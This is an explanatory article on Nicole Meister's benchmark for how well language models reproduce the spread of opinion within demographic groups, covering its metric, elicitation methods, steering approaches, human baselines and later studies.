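# Nicole Meister's work on matching language models to the spread of opinion within groups

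## Nicole Meister and the question of matching a group's range of opinion

Nicole Meister is a machine-learning researcher who began a doctorate at Stanford University in 2022. In her main work on AI alignment, she studies whether a large language model (a program such as GPT-4, which learns from text to predict the next word) can reproduce the way opinion divides inside a group of people. If 60% of Democrats favour a policy and 40% oppose it, a model standing in for Democrats should produce roughly the same split, rather than only "favour". Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) built a test of this ability in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. A version appeared in the proceedings of NAACL, a major conference on computational linguistics, in April 2025.

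Meister came to the subject from engineering and computer vision. Her CV, *Nicole Meister CV*, lists a Princeton degree in electrical and computer engineering, with minors in computer science, robotics and cognitive science, and research from October 2020 under Olga Russakovsky, who studies computer vision and its biases. Russakovsky's group, the Princeton Visual AI Lab, lists her 2022 senior thesis as *Towards Interpretable and Fair Computer Vision*. At Stanford she joined the natural language processing group, where her two co-authors on the benchmark, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Carlos Guestrin, advised her. Wonderfest's 2025 profile, *Nicole Meister*, describes her broad interest as methods and evaluation tools that make deployed models reliable and safe. Her earlier papers, on gender cues in image datasets and on test questions that leak into training data, also fit that description. As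 of April 2026, the benchmark is the latest paper she and Hashimoto share in dblp's bibliography of his work, *Tatsunori B. Hashimoto*.

### Why the most common answer misleads

The Pew Research Center once asked Americans how important it is for a person to believe in God in order to be good and moral. Of those who replied, 54.8% chose "important" and 45.2% chose "not important". If a researcher checks only whether a language model's answer matches the most common human answer, a model that answers "important" passes, just as it would if 99% of Americans had chosen "important". Meister and colleagues use this case to argue that the usual check measures agreement with the majority and leaves out everyone else, in this case nearly half the respondents.

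The error matters particularly because researchers already use language models as substitutes for human respondents, to try out survey questions before paying for a real poll or to populate simulated societies. If a pollster puts a draft question to a thousand simulated Democrats and gets the same answer from all of them, the pollster has learned very little about Democrats, even if most of them would give that answer.

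Researchers already disagreed about whether models could do better when Meister took up the question. Some social scientists had argued that a model trained on so much human writing could simulate demographic groups faithfully, while other teams had tried it and found the results inaccurate and stereotyped. Meister and colleagues attributed part of the disagreement to measurement. Teams had asked for opinions in different ways and on different topics, then compared conclusions as if they had run the same experiment.

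### Three kinds of pluralism

The work belongs to a line of research called pluralistic alignment, which tries to design AI systems that serve people whose values and opinions differ. Much of alignment practice trains a model on human ratings of its answers, and pooled ratings push the model towards whatever the average rater likes. Sorensen and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, set out three different things one could want instead:

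- **Overton pluralism.** The model's reply covers the whole range of reasonable answers. (The name comes from the Overton window, the range of positions that a society treats as acceptable.) Asked about God and morality, such a model would lay out both positions and the reasons people give for each.
- **Steerable pluralism.** A user can direct the model to a particular perspective and it answers faithfully from there, as a devout Catholic, say, or a secular humanist.
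- **Distributional pluralism.** Over many answers, the model matches the proportions in some population. On the Pew question it would answer "important" about 55% of the time.

A model could be an excellent Overton pluralist and still be useless for simulating a survey, because a balanced essay doesn't show how many people hold each view. A steerable model can also fail at this, though less obviously. When told to answer as a Republican, it may give the same stock Republican answers every time, even though real Republicans disagree with one another about most things.

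Meister's benchmark mostly tests a combination of steerable and distributional pluralism. The prompt names a group, and the score depends on how well the model reproduces the split of opinion within it. Sorensen and colleagues had acknowledged that little was known about how to train a model towards better distributional calibration. Meister and colleagues add a way to measure the problem and some evidence on which measurement choices change the result, but they do not offer a training method either.

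Distributional pluralism may not be desirable in an ordinary assistant. An answer drawn at random in proportion to national opinion is poor advice for someone with a moral question. The case for distributional pluralism is much stronger in simulation, where the user wants to know about a population, and that is the use Meister and colleagues have in mind.

### The metric

An opinion distribution is the share of a group that picks each answer to a survey question. Distributional alignment, as Meister and colleagues define it, is how closely a model's answer shares match those of a real group. They measure the mismatch with total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions:

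TV(y, ŷ) = ½ × Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|

Here yᵢ is the share of the real group that chose answer i, and ŷᵢ is the share the model gives to that answer. The sum is halved because any share the model wrongly adds to one answer must be taken from others, so the plain sum counts every mistake twice. A score of 0 is a perfect match, and 1 means no overlap. A score of 0.10 means one respondent in ten would have to switch answers to turn the real distribution into the model's.

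The benchmark scores a model by averaging this distance over all the questions for a group, and then over all the groups. Each group counts equally, whatever its size in the population. A lower distributional alignment score is better, despite the name.

On the Pew question, a model that always answers "important" has the distribution 100/0 and scores ½ × (|0.548 − 1| + |0.452 − 0|) = 0.452. A model that splits its answers evenly scores ½ × (0.048 + 0.048) = 0.048, close to the perfect score of 0. In general, a model that always gives the most common answer scores 1 minus that answer's share, which is the fraction of people who chose a different answer.

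This does what Meister wanted, but an even split may not reflect knowledge of the group. A model that knew nothing about what Americans think about God would also score 0.048 if it answered 50/50. A model that knew which side was ahead and guessed 60/40 would score 0.052, which is slightly worse. On any two-answer question, an even split scores better than putting 100% on the majority answer when that majority is below 75%. A good score on one closely divided question is therefore no evidence of knowledge, and a model's average score has to be compared with the average for blind guessing. Meister and colleagues report that spreading the answers evenly on every question scores 0.363 across their three datasets. A model has to score well below this to show that it knows much about the groups.

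They also report an error of about 0.71 for a baseline that always gives the group's most common answer. This number is hard to reconcile with their description of the baseline. By the formula above, it would mean that the most popular answer drew only about 29% of a group on average. If opinion were that evenly divided, an even spread would have an error well below 0.363, because on questions with four choices an error of that size requires a top answer with at least 37%. The calculation may have differed from the description. The comparison with the even spread is safer to rely on.

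### Why not KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which sums P(i) × log(P(i)/Q(i)) over the possible answers, is the more familiar tool for comparing distributions in machine learning. Meister and colleagues rejected it because it becomes infinite whenever Q gives zero to an answer that has some support in P. In their example of a three-answer question, P is 60/35/5 and Q is 60/40/0. The total variation distance is 0.05, but the KL divergence is infinite because the last term divides by zero.

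Zeros are common in this setting. Sometimes no respondent in a group picks a particular answer. A model that writes out percentages may put one of them at 0%, and a model that produces a short run of sampled answers may never produce a rare one. A single infinite score would make the average over hundreds of questions infinite. Adding a tiny amount to every answer would remove the zeros, but the scores would then depend heavily on the amount chosen.

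The objection to KL divergence is sound, but it doesn't by itself justify choosing total variation. Durmus and colleagues, whose data Meister uses, had compared distributions with the Jensen–Shannon distance, which is related to KL divergence but stays finite. Meister and colleagues' other argument for total variation, that people can interpret it, is better.

The choice has two drawbacks. In the three-answer example, a minority of one in twenty is missing from the second distribution, yet this counts as only a small error. Someone who cares about pluralism because small minorities tend to vanish might prefer a measure that penalizes such losses more heavily. Total variation also ignores the order of the answers. On a scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", moving a fifth of a group one step gives a distance of 0.20, and so does moving them from one end to the other. The earlier work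 by Santurkar and colleagues, on which Meister builds most directly, used a distance that accounts for order.

### The two inherited datasets

Any such test needs real opinion distributions to compare against, and Meister and colleagues took most of theirs from two existing collections.

The first is OpinionQA, which Santurkar and colleagues (2023) assembled from Pew's polls of Americans for *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* Hashimoto co-authored that paper, so the benchmark partly continues his own group's work. Santurkar and colleagues had picked out 500 questions on which subgroups often disagree. Meister and colleagues drew 100 of these at random, on subjects including science, politics and personal relationships, and used the answers of six groups: Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black respondents and White respondents.

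The second is GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues built from two cross-national surveys, the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey. Its groups are countries. Meister and colleagues kept only countries with at least 600 other responses in the data, because in one experiment they show the model a group's answers to similar questions, which requires a large pool of answers. This cut the number of countries from 138 to 19. They then took the 100 questions with the most disagreement between pairs of countries.

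The paper gives two accounts of how they measured that disagreement. In the main text, they compare text embeddings (numerical summaries of a question's wording), but in the appendix they use total variation distance between the countries' answers. Only the second makes much sense, since a question's wording doesn't show how far Japan and Pakistan differ on it.

One of their examples is a question about whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The last two columns of the table show the metric for two crude strategies: always giving the country's most common answer, and spreading the answers evenly.

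| Country | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Not a moral issue | Depends | Error, most common answer | Error, even spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | 1% | 95% | 2% | 2% | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| Japan | 67% | 6% | 25% | 2% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Britain | 39% | 9% | 47% | 5% | 0.53 | 0.36 |

The distance between Pakistan and Japan is 0.89, close to the maximum, so a model that gave one worldwide answer would have to be badly wrong about at least one of them. But disagreement between countries is different from disagreement within one. The most common answer summarizes Pakistan well, but it misdescribes more than half of Britain's population, and blind guessing does better there. Meister and colleagues selected their questions for disagreement between countries, while their argument against majority answers depends on disagreement within them. The resulting questions contain a mixture of the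 two.

The selection also affects how to read the scores. Representing the right group matters most on contested questions, so they make a demanding test, and a model's error on them may not carry over to a typical survey question. The two sets also differ in how lopsided their answers are. The even spread scores 0.486 on GlobalOpinionQA alone, against 0.363 over all the data, so the same raw score is a bigger achievement on the international questions than on the benchmark as a whole.

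### What the benchmark varies

Earlier studies mostly questioned a model in one fixed way and reported the results. Meister and colleagues keep the metric constant and vary three other things.

The first is how the model expresses a distribution. Santurkar and colleagues and Durmus and colleagues had both taken it from the model's log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each answer letter as its next token. A model can also write out a series of sampled answers or state percentages.

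The second is how the researcher steers the model towards a group. The prompt may mention no group, name one, or name one and include that group's real answers to five similar questions.

The third is the subject of the questions. Both inherited datasets deal largely with political and cultural values, and a great deal of published text states what each side is supposed to think about these. Meister and colleagues therefore collected their own dataset about which books people would like to read, where a group's leanings are much less explicit.

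## Three ways to get an opinion distribution out of a model

In Meister's results, the method of getting an opinion distribution from a model often matters more than the choice of model. GPT-4's average error on the benchmark ranges from 0.229 to 0.550 depending on the method.

### What goes in and what comes out

To read log-probabilities, as the earlier studies did, the researcher writes a prompt that names a group, gives a survey question with lettered answers, and asks for one letter. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every possible next token. The researcher reads the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D" where the answer belongs, ignores all other tokens, and rescales the four to add up to 1. *Speak vs. Know* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2026) gives the example of a question on how important family is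 in one's life, for which the output is 21% "very", 65% "rather", 10% "not very" and 4% "not at all". Asking the model for one letter thousands of times, with ordinary random sampling, would give roughly the same shares.

The sequence method asks the model to write 30 sampled answers in a row, which might begin ABBBAABDD. The researcher counts the letters, so 18 Bs out of 30 means 60% for B. Each letter can depend on the ones before it, so the draws aren't independent. When Meister and colleagues examined such sequences for a simulated coin, they found that the probability of heads changed from one position to the next.

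For a verbalized distribution, the researcher asks the model for percentages, and the model writes something like "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". The researcher uses these numbers directly, without sampling.

Some models couldn't do the last two tasks. Llama 3 8B followed the sequence instructions 45% of the time and the percentage instructions 40% of the time. Meister and colleagues therefore used only five models that could follow both. Anthropic doesn't give its customers log-probabilities, so the two Claude models have no scores for the method that uses them.

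### The biased coin

The coin test requires no knowledge about people. Meister and colleagues told GPT-4 (the June 2023 version) how likely a coin was to land heads and asked it to simulate a flip. If the prompt gives heads a 70% chance, the model should put a probability of 0.7 on "H". GPT-4's log-probabilities were badly off, while its 30-flip sequences and stated percentages were much closer to the coin's true bias.

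The stated percentages are weak evidence here because the model only had to copy a number from the prompt. The sequences are better evidence, since GPT-4 could write a string of flips with about the right share of heads even though its probabilities for a single flip were wrong.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found a more extreme version in the later GPT-4o. They asked it 200 times for one draw from a 70/30 choice, and it gave the more likely answer every time. When they swapped the percentages, its answer switched too, so the model was using the instruction. Across five such tasks, the average distance from the target was 0.52 when the model gave one answer per request, and 0.03 both when it wrote a list of examples and when it stated percentages.

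### Scores on real opinions

The table shows the benchmark's main results, averaged over the three datasets, the groups and both ways of steering a model towards a group. The last row is the knowledge-to-simulation gap, explained below.

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 70B | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized | 0.226 | 0.229 | 0.244 | 0.254 | 0.291 |
| Sequence | 0.325 | 0.278 | 0.328 | 0.309 | 0.318 |
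| Log-probabilities, temperature-scaled | – | 0.273 | 0.469 | – | 0.296 |
| Log-probabilities, raw | – | 0.550 | 0.495 | – | 0.455 |
| Knowledge-to-simulation gap | 44% | 21% | 35% | 21% | 9% |

Every model beat the even split's score of 0.363 with both percentages and sequences, but all three models tested with raw log-probabilities did worse than the even split. Earlier studies that relied on log-probabilities therefore underestimated how well models could do this task.

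Log-probabilities may still contain information about a group. Liu and colleagues found that the top answers from log-probabilities and from stated percentages came about equally close to the top human answer. The two methods differ in how widely they spread opinion across the answers. On a scale where 0 means everything on one answer and 1 means an even split, human opinion in Meister's three datasets averages 0.75. Log-probabilities from six newer models averaged 0.32, and the same models' stated percentages averaged 0.85.

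The stated percentages are thus somewhat too flat, which can give a model undeserved credit. Liu and colleagues ranked 66 countries and regions by how closely their opinions matched the percentages from OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, when the prompt named no country. Mongolia came second, even though the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. Mongolian opinion happens to be spread nearly evenly, so flat percentages fit it well.

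They also found that, averaged over three models, the top answer in a model's percentages differed from its top answer by log-probability on 37% of World Values Survey questions. A good verbalized score therefore doesn't reliably predict how the same model will respond when asked to answer as one member of the group. To reduce this mismatch, they take a weighted average of the two distributions. Across six models and Meister's three datasets, this raised agreement with the model's own top answer from 71.6% to 95.6%, but it also raised the error against real opinion from 0.288 to 0.338. Whether the averaging is worthwhile depends on the use, and someone who only wants to estimate public opinion has no reason to accept the extra error.

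### Temperature scaling

If log-probabilities are too concentrated, one can try to flatten them with temperature scaling, which raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. A temperature τ above 1 flattens the distribution, and one below 1 sharpens it. With τ = 2, for instance, a 95/5 split becomes about 81/19. If the true split is 70/30, the error falls from 0.25 to 0.11.

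This halved GPT-4's error, from 0.550 to 0.273, slightly lower than the error of its sequences. But Meister and colleagues chose τ, separately for each dataset and steering method, to minimize the distance to the true answers, which a pollster with a new question doesn't have. The 0.273 therefore can't be fairly compared with the other scores, though it shows how much of the error a single well-chosen correction can remove. A pollster who has real answers to similar questions could fit τ to those and hope that it works for the new one.

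Llama 3 70B gained little from temperature scaling, and its results don't quite fit the description of the procedure. A temperature of 1 changes nothing, so the best τ should never do worse than no scaling, but Llama's error on GlobalOpinionQA rose from 0.455 to 0.491.

Temperature scaling also can't change which answer is most likely, and the temperature required is sometimes impractical. On some of the synthetic targets used by Jang and colleagues, GPT-4o favoured one answer so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would take a temperature near 17, while OpenAI's interface allows at most 2.

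### The knowledge-to-simulation gap

Meister and colleagues treat the stated percentages as a measure of what a model knows about a group, and the sequence as a measure of how well it can simulate the group. They define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as

gap = (sequence error ÷ verbalized error) − 1

For GPT-4, the gap was 0.278 ÷ 0.229 − 1, or about 21%. Claude 3 Opus had the best percentages of the five models, but its gap was about 44%. Its sequences were worse than those of GPT-3.5, which had a gap of 9%.

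Part of this gap is sampling noise. Even a perfect sampler that knew the group's true distribution would rarely match it exactly with only 30 answers. Meister and colleagues measured this noise by drawing 30 answers at a time from the real distributions, and found an average error of 0.115. Stating the distribution as percentages avoids this sampling error. The paper reports the 0.115 alongside the other scores but doesn't account for it when calculating the gap.

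Sampling noise can be estimated for a question with a true 70/30 split and 30 sampled answers. (The arithmetic in the rest of this subsection is not Meister's.) With two possible answers, the total variation distance is the absolute difference between the sampled share and the true share of either answer. The sampled share has a standard deviation of √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 30) = 0.084. The average absolute error of a roughly normal quantity is about 0.8 times its standard deviation, which gives 0.067 here. (The exact binomial figure is 0.066.) The average distance grows with the number of possible answers and is about 0.126 for four equally popular ones.

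It is tempting to subtract 0.115 from each sequence score, but that would put GPT-4 at 0.163, far below its verbalized error. Noise and error don't simply add up, because a random miss often cancels part of a mistake. Suppose again that the truth is 70/30:

- If a model states 75/25, its verbalized error is 0.05. Thirty perfect draws from 75/25 miss the truth by about 0.076 on average. The gap is about 50%, although the sampling is flawless.
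- If a model states 95/5, its verbalized error is 0.25. Thirty perfect draws from 95/5 also miss by 0.25 on average, so the gap is zero.

So the measure penalizes models with good knowledge of the group more heavily. GPT-3.5's 9% doesn't show that it samples well, since its sequences were less accurate than GPT-4's.

Noise can add at most about 0.126 to the error on a question with four answers. On the book questions, when the prompt only named the group, Opus's error was 0.285 with percentages and 0.483 with sequences. That rise of 0.198 is more than noise can add, so some of it must be a real failure to sample. On OpinionQA, with the same kind of prompt, Opus's error rose by only 0.044, and noise could account for all of it.

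A fairer test would draw 30 answers from each model's stated percentages and compare their error with that of the model's sequence. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses a related correction when the prompt states the target. Its "excess" distance is the measured distance minus the distance a perfect sampler would get with the same number of draws, so perfect sampling scores 0.

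### Sampling outside the model

For models with a large gap, Meister and colleagues advise asking for percentages and doing the sampling outside the model. A random-number generator can turn "A: 40%, B: 60%" into a thousand answers in those proportions.

Later evidence supports this for estimating opinion. Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o 100 OpinionQA questions and compared two procedures. In one, the model answered each question as 100 different personas, whose race, sex, age, education, income and party followed a real Pew sample. In the other, it stated the population's percentages in a single reply. The error was 0.46 for the personas and 0.22 for the stated percentages. Personas copied from the actual respondents to each question did no better (0.48). Even on the 25 questions where the stated percentages were least accurate, their error was 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the personas.

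This procedure gives the share of a group that chooses each answer, but a survey simulation often needs simulated individuals. Suppose a model estimates that 60% of a group support one policy and 60% support another. Drawing the answers independently would make 36% of the simulated respondents support both, but the real figure could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Any study of how opinions go together, or of how one person's views change in conversation, needs information that separate percentages leave out.

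For such uses, Jang and colleagues propose keeping one request per simulated person but varying the order of the answers, the wording of the question and the position of the persona in the prompt. This cut the error from 0.46 to 0.36 without adding requests, but that is still well above the 0.22 from stated percentages.

### Why post-training narrows the answers

Pretrained models, which have only learned to predict text, are better at sampling than the assistants built from them. Jang and colleagues compared three pretrained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with their assistant versions, using synthetic targets and one answer per request. For Llama, the average error rose from 0.19 in the pretrained model to 0.34 in the assistant. It rose from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen.

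The change is easier to follow in OLMo-2, because its developers released the model at each stage of post-training. The pretrained model's error was 0.236. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, to 0.411 after training on preferences between answers, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable solutions. Extra training in itself doesn't seem to be the cause, since a version of Qwen with much more pretraining, largely on code, sampled slightly better than the original.

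One proposed explanation is "typicality bias", people's tendency to favour the more conventional of two answers even if both are equally correct. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarizes the argument that a reward learned perfectly from such ratings would still push a model towards typical answers, and that collecting more ratings wouldn't help. This is plausible for the preference stage, but it can't be the full explanation, because OLMo-2 had already got worse before that stage and Mistral's developers describe a process without reinforcement learning from human ratings. A simpler contributor may be that most post-training rewards one good answer at a time, so it doesn't reward variety across answers.

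Narrowing isn't inevitable. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models are too varied on some datasets, and that further training on examples can correct the spread in either direction. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025), by Sorensen, who had set out the three kinds of pluralism, and colleagues, presents a form of post-training meant to preserve the spread. The assistant versions of Gemma and Qwen had worse-calibrated probabilities than their pretrained versions in all ten comparisons. Models trained with the new method had the best calibration in 9 of 15 cases.

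Verbalized Sampling, a 2025 technique, uses only the prompt. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the user asks for five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, then draws one at random from the list. This is close to Meister's advice, but applied to free text instead of survey answers. Its advantage over simpler prompts is doubtful. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared it with a plain request for many answers. With up to 100 answers from GPT-4o, the plain request covered 93% of the valid answers and Verbalized Sampling covered 87%.

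### Newer models

The models in Meister's table date from 2023 and 2024, but the gap has not closed in models released up to the summer of 2026. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models match people's answers to a personality questionnaire. The simulated distribution pools the answers a model gave as one person at a time. For the verbalized distribution, the model stated how answers would be spread across the whole population. Error was measured by Wasserstein distance, roughly how far answers must move along the five-point scale to match the real ones.

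| | Simulated from demographics | Verbalized | Simulated from 49 other answers | Verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.44 |

When the models had only a person's demographics, simulation had about twice the error of stated percentages. When they had the person's answers to the other 49 questions, simulation was slightly more accurate, probably because real differences between respondents supplied the variety that the model fails to produce itself. Simulations built on rich data about individuals may avoid much of this problem, but most pollsters won't have such data for the people they want to simulate.

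These figures can't be compared directly with Meister's percentages, because Huang and colleagues used a different distance measure and asked for single answers instead of a 30-answer sequence. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), the closest recent check on sequences, Zhao, Du and Wang asked 11 models for random numbers from 15 known distributions. When models wrote many numbers in one reply, the median model passed the statistical tests on 7% of the distributions. When each number was requested separately, 10 of the 11 models passed on none. Sequences still work better than single answers, but neither is reliable by a strict standard.

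Log-probabilities have not clearly improved either. Liu and colleagues' results on Meister's datasets imply an average error of about 0.58 for GPT-4.1 when the prompt only names the group, against 0.57 for the original GPT-4. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, did better at about 0.43. (The two studies used different sets of countries, so small differences mean little.)

Training can reduce the sampling failure. Arabi and colleagues had a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, draw many answers to the same prompt. They based the reward for each answer on how its share of the other draws compared with its target share. If the target is 70% heads and 90% of the other draws are heads, another "heads" gets a penalty and a "tails" gets a reward. After training on urn draws and GlobalOpinionQA, the model's excess error fell by 61% to 72% on Meister's book questions, which were not in its training data. The prompts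 stated the correct percentages, so the result measures how well the model samples, not what it knows about readers. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, dropped by 2.1 points.

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained models to match human answers and found that the improvement carried over to new questions in the same domain. How well it carried over to other topics depended on how closely related they were. Some of the trained models lost their ability to write creatively.

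## Steering a model towards a group, and how well people do the same task

The errors quoted so far are averages across two ways of telling a model which group to represent. Persona steering gives the model only the group's name, while few-shot steering adds some of the group's real survey answers. Separating the two gives a better idea of what the models had already learned about these groups.

### Persona and few-shot steering

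In persona steering, the prompt contains an instruction such as "Please simulate an answer from a group of Democrats." In few-shot steering, Meister and colleagues add five similar questions with the group's answers. This imitates the situation of a pollster who has old survey data on a topic and wants to predict the answers to a new question.

To choose the five examples, they used text embeddings to find the ten questions most similar to the target question, then kept the five whose answer distributions were the most distinct. Surveys often repeat a question with small changes, and they wanted to prevent a model from doing well by copying the answers to a near-duplicate. The paper doesn't specify what the distributions had to be distinct from. If it was the answers to the target question, a pollster couldn't choose examples this way, because those answers are what the pollster wants to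 find out.

The table shows each model's error when it stated percentages, on OpinionQA and on a set of questions about books (explained below).

| | OpinionQA, no group | Persona | Few-shot | Books, no group | Persona | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.400 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.230 | 0.248 | 0.208 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.452 | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.210 | 0.285 | 0.207 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.396 | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.237 | 0.257 | 0.208 |
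| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.427 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.265 | 0.297 | 0.221 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.394 | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.219 | 0.239 | 0.226 |
| Even split | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.223 |

Few-shot steering beat persona steering for every model here. Meister and colleagues are more cautious, saying this held for people and for every model except GPT-3.5, because they base the result on the sequence method. With sequences, GPT-3.5 got worse on OpinionQA when it saw the examples (from 0.317 to 0.339). Opus gained the most from the examples, and its 0.146 on OpinionQA is the best score in the benchmark. GPT-4 gained almost nothing on the same questions.

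The examples don't help in every setup. Liu and colleagues read log-probabilities from six newer models, and their results imply that the examples lowered the average error on books from 0.61 to 0.56 but raised it on OpinionQA from 0.46 to 0.50. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025), Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues gave four pretrained models five examples each, and all four predicted OpinionQA slightly worse than with the best prompt that only named the group. Suh and colleagues suspect this was because the prompt required the models to reply in a structured data format.

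The scores without a named group are harder to interpret. On OpinionQA, all five models did worse than an even split, and naming a group cut GPT-4's error by more than half. Knowledge of the particular group probably doesn't account for all of that improvement. National opinion lies roughly halfway between men's and women's, so a model that can estimate either should do nearly as well with an estimate for the whole country. Perhaps naming a group also led the model to predict a survey result instead of answering the question itself.

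Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, found no such jump. They scored five models' stated percentages on a different selection of OpinionQA questions, with 100 being a perfect match. The average was 83.5 without a demographic label and 83.4 with one.

### What people would like to read

Meister and colleagues collected the NYT Book Opinions dataset themselves. It covers 235 books that *The New York Times* had judged among the best of the past two decades. Each of 346 people saw the title, author, genre and a summary of 26 books, and rated how likely they were to read each one on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The groups are Democrats, Republicans, men and women, and each group gave about 18 ratings per book.

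Republicans were more interested than Democrats in *Redeployment*, a story collection by a former Marine, and *Washington's Crossing*, about the Revolutionary War. Democrats were more interested in Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* and the novel *A Short History of Women*.

The models overestimated how much Democrats want to read. With persona steering, the five models on average gave a Democrat a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a book, but 33% of real Democrats' ratings were "very unlikely". The models gave "very likely" a 25% chance, compared with a real figure of 12%. Meister and colleagues call this a stereotype because the models also predicted that Democrats read more than Republicans. Without that difference, the models might just be overestimating how much everyone wants to read. People who guessed the ratings made the same mistake to a smaller degree.

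Few-shot steering reduced the exaggeration considerably. The table above suggests it was needed because, on books, all five models were less accurate when the group was named than when no group was named. For Opus, the five examples did little more than restore the accuracy lost by naming the group.

Meister and colleagues recommend reporting results for each group separately (disaggregated evaluation), because an average can hide an error of this kind. They also recommend using real survey data as examples whenever it is available.

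### Whether book tastes are harder to steer towards

Meister and colleagues conclude that steering is harder outside politics and culture. The raw errors can't show this, because an even split scores 0.381 on OpinionQA and 0.223 on books. Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, a later and larger benchmark, use a scale that allows for the difference:

score = 100 × (1 − model's error ÷ even split's error)

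An even split scores 0 and a perfect match scores 100. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are not Meister's. The best persona-steered result is 52 on OpinionQA and −1 on books. The books score comes from GPT-3.5 with the sequence method, which had the lowest error, 0.226. The best few-shot results are 62 on OpinionQA and 7 on books. By this measure, the models estimated political opinion moderately well, but book tastes little or no better than an even split would.

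The comparison is still unfair to the models, because the book data are noisy. The "true" distribution for a book comes from 18 people's ratings, and another 18 people from the same group would have given a somewhat different one. So even a model that predicted the whole group's ratings exactly would differ from the measured distribution.

The sampling noise estimated earlier was about 0.126 for 30 answers spread evenly over four choices. This noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so with 18 ratings it is 0.126 × √(30 ÷ 18), or about 0.16.

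The paper's own figures support this estimate. On the book data, the noise that Meister and colleagues measured for 30 draws implies noise of about 0.15 for 18 draws. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, a study of simulated experiments, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) make the general point that small samples bias measured total variation upwards.

A perfect model would therefore score about 0.16 on books, so no model could improve on an even split by more than about 0.06. Opus with few-shot steering improved on the even split by 0.016, roughly a quarter of the possible improvement. That is much better than its score of 7 out of 100 implies, but still well below its 62 on OpinionQA, where the samples are far larger and noise matters little. So the evidence still supports the claim that models do worse on books, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

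It's less clear that the failure is in steering. A model can only be steered between groups that differ, and with 18 ratings each, two groups with identical tastes would appear to differ by about 0.23 on an average book. Some of the 235 books probably do divide the parties, and Obama's memoir is a plausible example. For most of the books, the data don't show whether the model fails to represent Republican tastes or those tastes hardly differ from Democratic ones. More ratings per book would help settle this.

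### How well people do

Meister and colleagues also gave the task to paid crowd workers, 246 for OpinionQA and 374 for books. Each person answered a question, then estimated the percentages for a group, either from its name alone or with the same kind of examples the models received. Every question received four estimates. They collected no human baseline for GlobalOpinionQA because most of the available workers would have known too little about the countries.

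| | Average error, OpinionQA and books |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.204 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.219 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.225 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.235 |
| People | 0.250 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.259 |

All the models in this table stated percentages. Four of the five beat the people, by margins larger than the statistical uncertainty. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that models can't significantly outperform "weak human baselines".

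The 0.250 figure may make individuals look more accurate than they are. The paper reports separate scores for people estimating their own group and other groups, and these average about 0.276. The most natural explanation is that the lower figure comes from averaging the four estimates before scoring them, which tends to cancel out individual mistakes.

Given only a group's name, people had an error of 0.297 for their own group and 0.322 for others on OpinionQA, and 0.281 for their own group and 0.273 for others on books. None of the differences was statistically significant. There is therefore little sign that ignorance of Republicans and men weakened the human baseline, even though about 70% of the workers were Democrats and about two-thirds were women.

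On books, people did worse in every condition than they would have by putting 25% on each answer without reading the summary.

Meister and colleagues are unimpressed that models perform at about this level, because people are known to be bad at the task. Earlier research on the "perception gap" found that Americans misjudge what the other party believes. No social scientist would replace a survey of Republicans with other people's guesses about how Republicans would answer, so matching those guesses doesn't qualify a model to replace the survey either. The argument is right about what a pollster needs, but crowd workers are a weak standard. A comparison with professional pollsters would show more about how hard the questions are.

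### Training and correcting the models

Later researchers have improved on prompts by training models on survey results. Suh and colleagues collected 3,362 questions from Pew's polls and the General Social Survey, another long-running American survey. They trained four pretrained models on how 22 groups answered Pew questions that weren't in OpinionQA. Training reduced Llama 3 70B's error on OpinionQA to 0.094, compared with 0.138 for the best prompt. These errors are Wasserstein distances, so they can't be compared with Meister's. An even split across the answers scored 0.178, while resampling the real respondents gave 0.031, about the best that any method could do.

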